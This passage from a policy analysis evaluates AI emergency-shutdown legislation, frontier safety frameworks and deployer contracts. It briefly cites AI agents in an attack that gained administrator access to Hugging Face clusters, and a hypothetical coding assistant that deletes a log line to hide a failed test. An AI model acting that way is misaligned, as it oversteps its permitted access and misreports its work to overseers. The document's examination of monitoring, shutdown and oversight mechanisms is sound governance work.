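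For the second case, suppose several supermarket chains use an AI agent to order their food. The developer trained it with computing power worth $200 million and earned $2 billion from it last year. After a faulty update, the agent cancels deliveries across the country. Losses run at $5 million an hour for 30 hours and reach $150 million. The bill covers the incident because the developer has released the model, nobody intended the agent's conduct, and the damage exceeds $100 million.

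But losses pass $100 million only after 20 hours. An order based on the damage figure could prevent at most the last $50 million of losses, and nobody could add up the losses of several supermarket chains that quickly. The Secretary might act earlier by calling the episode loss of control, because that definition includes a system that disregards instructions in a high-stakes setting. It is debatable whether a faulty ordering program fits that definition.

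The company's report would be no help. It has 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, so a company that recognised the problem at the 20-hour mark could report two weeks after the harm had ended. If losses had continued at the same rate for those 15 days, they would have grown by another $1.8 billion:

15 × 24 × $5 million = $1.8 billion

The same period would have been too long at Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after the main attack ended. Even if the period had started with the alert on 27 June, it would have ended on 12 July, when the agents already had administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters. The bill has no shorter deadline for imminent danger, but the state laws allow only 24 hours when lives are at risk. A federal bill should copy that rule and extend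 it to incidents that are still spreading.

While the damage threshold may be met too late, the definition of concealment could apply far too often. It includes any capability, intention or action that a system conceals from a monitor, however trivial. A coding assistant that deletes one line from a log to hide a failed test would qualify. If that happened in one in a million sessions, and customers ran 100 million sessions a day, the company would have 100 covered incidents a day. The requirement that an order be "proportionate" should stop the Secretary from shutting down a model over a deleted line, but the company would still have to report each case.

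Klaassen and Frazier object in Lawfare that kill switch proposals leave unclear when using one would be justified, and these definitions support their objection. Anthropic's draft errs in the opposite direction by setting too high a standard. Requiring an imminent catastrophic risk would allow action before people die, unlike the damage threshold in Lieu's bill, but the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly not have qualified.

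The trigger would work better if the law separated reporting from stopping. Companies could report minor concealment in a monthly summary. The government could order a stop if a system had caused serious harm, or if there was good evidence that it would do so before the company could contain it. The Kill Switch Act already uses a "credible risk" of an incident as the point when companies might begin their own graduated measures, but it doesn't let the Secretary issue an order on that basis.

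### Agency or court

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision, acting through CISA's director, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the country's top intelligence official. Judges would be involved only afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a court first. California's summary gives the power to "the state" without naming an official.

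The United States already uses both systems for dangerous workplaces. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out at once, and the mine's owner can challenge the order later. In most other workplaces, an inspector has to ask the employer to remove the danger, and the government has to go to court if the employer refuses.

The main argument for an agency is speed. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator access within about a day of first getting in. CISA also has staff who can read a security log, while a judge would be hearing about the model for the first time. The sponsors' case for the bill depends on emergencies like this, in which every hour of delay adds to the harm.

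The reason to involve a court is that an unjustified order could do serious damage. Officials might misread the evidence, or a government might use the power against a company that had criticised it. A shutdown also affects customers who did nothing wrong. If intelligence agencies hold the evidence, outsiders could find it hard to tell a mistake from an abuse.

How these arguments balance depends on how often the agency would be wrong. Suppose a court hearing delays each order by 24 hours while harm continues at $5 million an hour, so that every justified order costs an extra $120 million. Suppose also that a wrongful order costs the company and its customers $1 billion and that the court would prevent 80% of these, saving an average of $800 million per wrongful order. If *q* is the share of orders that are wrongful, asking the court first is worthwhile when:

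*q* × $800 million > (1 − *q*) × $120 million

This is true when *q* is above about 13%. If the harm ran at $50 million an hour, the delay would be worth it only if the agency were wrong at least 60% of the time. But judges already approve some search warrants by telephone at night. If a judge on call could decide in two hours and still catch 80% of wrongful orders, the threshold in the first example would fall to about 1%. The judge would probably catch fewer, having heard only the government's side. If the judge caught only 20%, the threshold would be about 5%.

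The calculation leaves out deaths, which make delay much harder to accept. It also leaves out a compromise that federal surveillance law uses. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. A shutdown law could let the agency stop a model for 72 hours and require a judge's approval for anything longer. This would limit how long a wrongful order could last without delaying the first response.

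Companies may be safer with such a law than without one. The government used export-control powers to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so it can already act against some models without a procedure designed for AI emergencies. A law creating such a procedure would limit this only if it also barred the government from using other powers to get around it. The Kill Switch Act contains no such prohibition.

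### Graduated measures

Klaassen and Frazier also ask what a kill switch would shut off. The Kill Switch Act allows for measures short of shutting off the whole model. When CISA writes the rule, it must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, limit its computing power, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move the people who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These measures resemble the "deployment corrections" that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023, and the bill uses the same term.

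In the supermarket example, the Secretary could order the developer to return customers to the version they used before the faulty update. The shops would have an ordering system again within hours, whereas a full shutdown would leave them placing thousands of orders by telephone. If an agent were breaking into hospitals, an earlier version might be just as dangerous, and suspension would be safer.

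The bill requires CISA to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure when it writes the general rule, but the clause on emergency orders has no such requirement. An official under pressure might therefore stop a model before learning that it was helping to run an electricity grid. The company has to notify its users "to the extent practicable", but it can do so after the order arrives. The emergency clause should require the Secretary to ask the company which critical services use the model, and to choose the narrowest measure that would end the danger. The government should not have to wait if the company can't answer within an hour.

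### Time limits, court review and restart

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force during this time. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would fail automatically, so the agency could avoid defending a weak order by not responding. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

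For a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, an order that stopped all its models could cost nearly $1 billion in revenue before the Secretary had to respond:

7 × $137 million ≈ $960 million

The order has no expiry date, so it would last until the Secretary lifted it or a court overturned it. The Secretary must report each order to Congress but has no deadline for doing so. A time limit would shift the burden of proof to officials, who could no longer keep a model off just by declining to revisit the order. Under the 72-hour limit described above, the judge could renew an order for up to two weeks at a time if the danger continued.

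The bill is stronger on proving that a stop took place. The company must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA must then check this by audit, inspection or another forensic method. These requirements are sensible because a company may wrongly believe it has stopped every copy.

No comparable rule governs the restart. The government would have no stated test for deciding when the model was safe to turn back on, so the decision could depend on political pressure from customers who want their service back or from people frightened by the incident. The law should let the company apply to restart at any time and have an independent expert review its evidence that the fault is repaired. If the agency missed a deadline of perhaps ten days, the application should go to the judge. Under the present text, a request for reconsideration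 lapses instead.

### Penalties

A company that violated an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. For the company earning $50 billion a year, the higher penalty is about 15% of one day's revenue:

$20 million ÷ $137 million ≈ 14.6%

If the order stopped all of the company's sales, the company would lose $137 million in revenue a day but might save $57 million on electricity and other costs, for a net loss of $80 million. The fine would be a quarter of that. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in only about $1.4 million a day, so the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. Relative to revenue, the penalty is therefore heaviest for the smallest companies covered, even though the largest are the most likely to have the most capable models.

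Few executives would openly defy the government to save $60 million a day, because the Secretary could refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order, and anyone who ignores a court can go to prison. A company is more likely to delay. It might spend two days asking what the order meant, which would cost it at most $40 million while it took in $274 million in sales. A fine of $20 million or one full day's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, would remove most of the incentive to delay.

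The bill's grace period is a bigger weakness. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a late form or a broken reporting system. But suppose the Secretary orders a model shut down and the switch doesn't work. The company could call this a technical defect, repair the switch on the 29th day and owe nothing, although the daily fines might otherwise have reached $580 million. The grace period should not apply to emergency orders, or to any fault that a required test would have found.

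The Secretary must also consider a company's good faith and whether it disclosed the violation itself. This requirement is worth keeping because a company that expects the maximum fine whatever it does has little reason to admit that its shutdown has failed.

### Capping recursive self-improvement

An emergency order may come too late if AI systems are improving one another faster than officials can follow. California therefore recommends a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the governor's summary describes as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". It also recommends more openness about how far companies have automated their research.

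If a law used that definition literally, a company could avoid the cap by having one employee click "approve" each morning. The experiments on human approval suggest how little that might achieve. A cap needs a quantity that an inspector can measure, and each of the obvious choices has a drawback:

| What the law would cap | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Computing power for training runs that AI systems design | Companies could divide one large run into many small ones |
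| Share of research decisions that no person reviews | A hurried review would count the same as a careful one |
| How much AI speeds up the company's research | Estimates are uncertain, and the company holds the data |

The dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows how difficult the last measure would be to enforce. If the law had capped the speed-up at a factor of 2, nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic was above the cap, because the estimates were so close to it.

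A limit on computing power would be easier to check. For example, a company might need state approval once AI systems had designed training runs totalling 10^25 operations in a month. Counting the monthly total would prevent the company from avoiding the limit by splitting one run into ten. But researchers may find ways to improve a model with much less computing power. Inspectors would also still have to determine whether a person or an AI system had designed a run when both had worked on it.

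The strongest argument for a cap is that people need time to test each new model before it helps build the next, and the strongest objection is that a cap would slow useful work, including safety research, while developers elsewhere continued. California could begin with a pause that lasts only until an independent evaluator has tested the new model. This would be a weaker measure than a cap on model capabilities, but the state could justify it on present evidence and enforce it without measuring the speed of research.

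### Federal and state powers

Congress can preempt, or override, state law. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's recommendations or use them as a floor. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

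An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected at the time that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". A three-year limit at least makes Congress return to the subject. But OpenAI's models went from posing no severe cyber risk to a possible Critical rating in less than 16 months, so more than two changes of that size could happen within three years.

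Uniform rules have advantages in an emergency. A company can handle one reporting form and one chain of command more easily than 50 of each. Under separate state rules, one state could order a developer to shut a model down while another orders it to keep the model running for the hospitals that depend on it. A model on the internet has no separate version for California, so a California order could also cut off customers in Ohio who had no say in it.

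A federal law could remove a state's power to stop a model without creating a federal one. Suppose California enacts its emergency power in 2027, and Congress then passes a law that sets uniform standards for audits and reports but includes no power to order a shutdown. If the courts read that law as covering all of catastrophic risk, California would lose its power, and the federal government would have to rely on export controls or similar laws written for other purposes to stop a model.

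The Kill Switch Act mostly avoids this problem. It would exempt the information that companies submit from state open-records laws, but it has no general clause overriding state safety rules. A broader federal law could likewise override a state requirement only where the federal law contains an equivalent one. If both governments had shutdown powers, the law could give federal orders priority and make state orders lapse after 48 hours unless the federal agency or a judge extended them. California could then act if the federal agency was slow to respond, but it could not keep a national service shut down for more than 48 hours on its own.

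## Putting the requirements into voluntary frameworks and contracts

While legislators debate a shutdown duty, most of the controls described so far bind a company only if it promises to adopt them. A developer can make that promise in its frontier safety framework, and a deployer can make it in a contract with a developer, customer or insurer. Many of these promises are worded so loosely that nobody could show a company had broken one.

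### From threshold to decision

Under a frontier safety framework, a company defines a dangerous level of ability, tests whether a model has reached it, adds the safeguards that the level requires, and then decides whether to proceed or pause.

OpenAI rates a model High if, for example, it could help a novice create a known biological threat. The company must then protect the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A group of senior staff assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders.

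At the Critical level, safeguards have to be in place during development. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard, so it decides when the halt can end. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and security during those weeks, and the short interval does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

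### Three companies' current frameworks

The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Promises to delay development and release in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | Halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Internal use | Publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | At High in cybersecurity, requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
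| Outside review | Mandatory if a model can automate AI research and the public risk report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors, requests it | Consults outside experts; the board committee provides oversight |
| Weaker competitors | Makes no promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | May adjust its safeguards, under conditions |

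Under Google's framework, too, the decision to release a model depends on a written argument that the model is safe. In September 2025, Google extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for machine-learning research. Like Anthropic, it has presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's precautions achieve little if others take none.

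Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's thresholds require the kind of hard stop the grid operator needs. When a company halts development, its staff stop working on the model, but the copies customers are already using keep running.

OpenAI's exception for competitors has limits. According to AiNews, OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm. It has also promised to publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under the exception. But the norm can fall. If every developer promised only to be slightly better than the average, they could all weaken their safeguards together and still keep their promises for a while.

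### What Anthropic changed in version 3

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not steal it and cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, which it could do without achieving the protection it was looking for.

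Anthropic says it made the change because one developer cannot control the total risk. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models that can automate AI research: when it has a clear lead, and when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they are safe. Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are level, and one rival's safeguards are too weak to support such an argument. Neither promise would apply, yet the pressure to cut corners would be greatest in a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but this does not commit it to pausing.

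The company has also revised the threshold on which these promises depend. One way for a model to cross it is by doubling the rate of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that progress has to become much faster than it was before AI contributed significantly to research. Suppose that AI improved ninefold a year in the past, and would now improve only threefold a year without help from AI tools. If the tools keep the rate at ninefold, they have doubled it, because two years of threefold improvement also make a ninefold improvement:

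3 × 3 = 9

This would not cross the threshold under the July wording, because the overall pace is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that a steady trend may well continue without accelerating. That is reasonable, but the wording changed only a month before Anthropic had to judge, in a risk report, how close it was to the threshold.

Under version 3, Anthropic also began publishing a risk report every three to six months and sharing the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models are also dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

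*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the policy's added transparency but notes that this still relies largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI is concerned that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writes that the company could always revise the policy, although readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

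In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause went further than Anthropic's policy clearly required. On 2 December, the company's policy page still listed the July text as the current version, so it could end the pause without amending the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He calls a halt to AI development itself infeasible and undesirable.

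### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. It comes from researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement.

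Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice found among the 12 companies for each criterion.

| Area | Example of what it covers | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | Safeguards, and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
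| Identification | Finding dangers nobody has listed yet | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company will accept | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy methods other industries already use. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in describing major decisions, including whether to pause development.

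These scores measure written promises, so a company with excellent controls but a short document would score badly, and a thorough document would score well even if staff ignored it. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could reasonably dispute the criteria because they build on a proposal by one of the study's co-authors. But "as appropriate" would be hard to defend as a commitment under any criteria.

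The scores are now out of date. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%. Under the same criteria, version 3 would probably lose points for dropping the firm commitment to pause and gain some for its risk reports. In May, OpenAI (2026) added its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google revised its framework in April.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses the area with the widest gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police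 yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

### The gap between developer and deployer

Under a voluntary framework, a developer rates its model, usually before anyone knows what a particular customer will connect it to. The developer of the grid agent's model could follow its framework fully while the operator linked the agent to maintenance software that can black out a city. Neither would have broken a promise, because the developer promised nothing about the link and the operator has no framework.

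Developers control some deployments. At Anthropic, the executive in charge of the policy checks that major contracts are consistent with it. A large deployment partnership would get this review, but a power company that accepts the standard online terms might not.

Developers also restrict access to their most dangerous models. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, only to authorised security researchers. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope the researchers set, according to *GPT‑6 Cyber*. A developer could likewise give a customer's agent control of critical infrastructure, such as pumps or power lines, only after seeing the customer's permission limits and the results of a shutdown drill.

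### Ways to bind a deployer

The payment card industry shows that private contracts can impose technical rules on very many businesses. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require shops to follow a common security standard for protecting card data. The shops' banks pass this requirement on in their own contracts, and a shop that ignores it risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. AI developers have similar leverage because they can cut off a customer's access to a model. But a shop cannot easily do without the main card networks, whereas a power company could switch to a developer with looser terms or download an open-weight model. Contract terms would therefore work better if the leading developers all adopted the same ones.

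A large customer can set requirements for its suppliers through procurement rules. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems before use, monitor them and provide human oversight. Agencies must stop using a noncompliant system unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. A group supported by the European Commission has published model AI contract clauses that public buyers in Europe can use. These measures cover only systems that governments buy or run, so they would not apply to a private grid operator unless a public customer passed the terms on to it.

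Insurers can refuse cover or charge more when controls are weak. In 2025, AIUC, an American start-up, began offering a standard, audits and insurance for AI agents as a package. Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

Insurance is least effective for the largest disasters, because a policy has a maximum payout. Suppose the grid agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in losses, and the operator's policy pays at most $50 million. The expected yearly costs are:

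Insurer: $50 million ÷ 10,000 = $5,000

Everyone: $10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million

An insurer has little reason to demand a $200,000 safeguard against a loss that costs it $5,000 a year on average, even if the safeguard would be worth the money to society. American nuclear operators face a similar problem. Federal law makes them buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion after an accident, but AI deployers have no equivalent.

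Customers and insurers can ask a company for certification. The best-known certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for assessing and handling risk, but not that a particular agent will stop within 60 seconds. Buyers who need evidence of that should ask for the result of the shutdown drill.

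### Writing a promise that someone can check

Suppose the grid operator's contract obliges it to "maintain human oversight" of its agent. A supervisor who looks at a screen once a day arguably satisfies this. A clause that an auditor could check would be more like this:

*The head of grid operations must ensure that no agent command moving the batteries more than 50 MW from the schedule takes effect until three approvers on the attached list have approved it. Each quarter, an independent auditor will submit 50 planted requests. If the approvers let more than two of these through, or if any unapproved command takes effect, the operator must restrict the agent to recommendations within one hour, notify the developer and insurer within 24 hours, and keep the restriction until the approvers pass a new test.*

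The clause names one person who is accountable for a failure. It also specifies a numerical threshold for when approval is required, a test run by someone other than the operator, and a consequence that takes effect without a lawsuit. The restriction costs the operator money every day, which gives the operator a reason to fix the problem quickly.

The pass mark needs as much thought as the wording. If the approvers really miss 10% of bad requests, they still have about an 11% chance of letting no more than two of the 50 through. If they miss only 2%, they have about an 8% chance of failing. Allowing no misses would catch almost every weak team, but would also fail the good team nearly two times in three:

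1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

Allowing two misses is the better choice here, because an operator that expects to fail the test for no good reason will try to negotiate it away. A more dangerous action would justify a larger sample.

Anthropic has written one goal in nearly this form. In February 2026, it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards. The method had to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal had a deadline, a measurable standard and a specified test, but Anthropic judged the result itself and set no penalty for missing the deadline. A contract clause based on this goal would need to add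 an outside judge and a penalty.

### The annex's matching table

The Cloud Security Alliance's annex includes a table that matches its controls to entries in other frameworks. A company might hope to use such a table to show a customer that one set of controls satisfies several standards.

Some of the table's references are wrong, and an auditor could not follow them. The table cites entries under "RESPOND" and "DETECT" in NIST's generative AI profile, but that profile's four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Detect and Respond belong to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The table also cites section 5 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has only four numbered sections and two appendices.

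A table that matches the annex's requirements to NIST's profile can mislead even when its references are correct. The closest match for a hard stop is probably Manage 2.4, which calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. It sets no time limit and does not require a test every 90 days. A company whose written shutdown procedure takes six hours might satisfy Manage 2.4, and the table would make it look as if the company also met the annex's 60-second limit.

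The reverse mistake is also possible. Anthropic's policy covers how Anthropic assesses its own models, so a power company cannot comply with it by installing a gateway. A useful table would give the exact version and entry, state whether the match is full or partial, and list what is missing. Until the annex has such a table, a deployer should check each reference against the original before putting it in a contract.

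### When flexibility is worth having

Companies have a good argument for keeping their frameworks easy to change. Anthropic's early policy required a full assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. The company found that this schedule led its teams to run frequent tests when they should have been developing better ones, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. If a law had fixed the interval at three months, the company might have kept running the weaker tests for years.

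The same freedom lets a company relax a requirement just as it becomes inconvenient. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it put the standard into effect for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that the dangers the standard addressed did not depend on an employee stealing the model, which may be true. But when the company that benefits from a change also decides whether to make it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change fixes a mistake in the standard or weakens it for convenience.

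Law can make a voluntary promise enforceable without specifying every detail of it. SB 53 does this by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Consumer protection law can have a similar effect. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted a binding order in 2012. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A contract can also make a deployer's promise enforceable. However, usually only the other party can sue, and a customer who wants to keep the service may prefer not to.

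All these methods share SB 53's drawback of encouraging companies to promise less. A law could prevent that by requiring every framework to contain certain promises and setting a minimum for each. For example, each company might have to state how quickly it can stop a model, with a limit of five minutes, and how often it tests the stop, with a limit of 90 days between tests. Companies would choose how to meet these limits and could promise something stricter.

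The law could also make promises slower to weaken than to strengthen. A stricter promise would take effect at once, while a weaker one would take effect 90 days after the company published its reasons. If a company discovered that a promise was doing harm, the regulator could shorten the delay. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but the original standard would have applied when it released Claude Opus 4.
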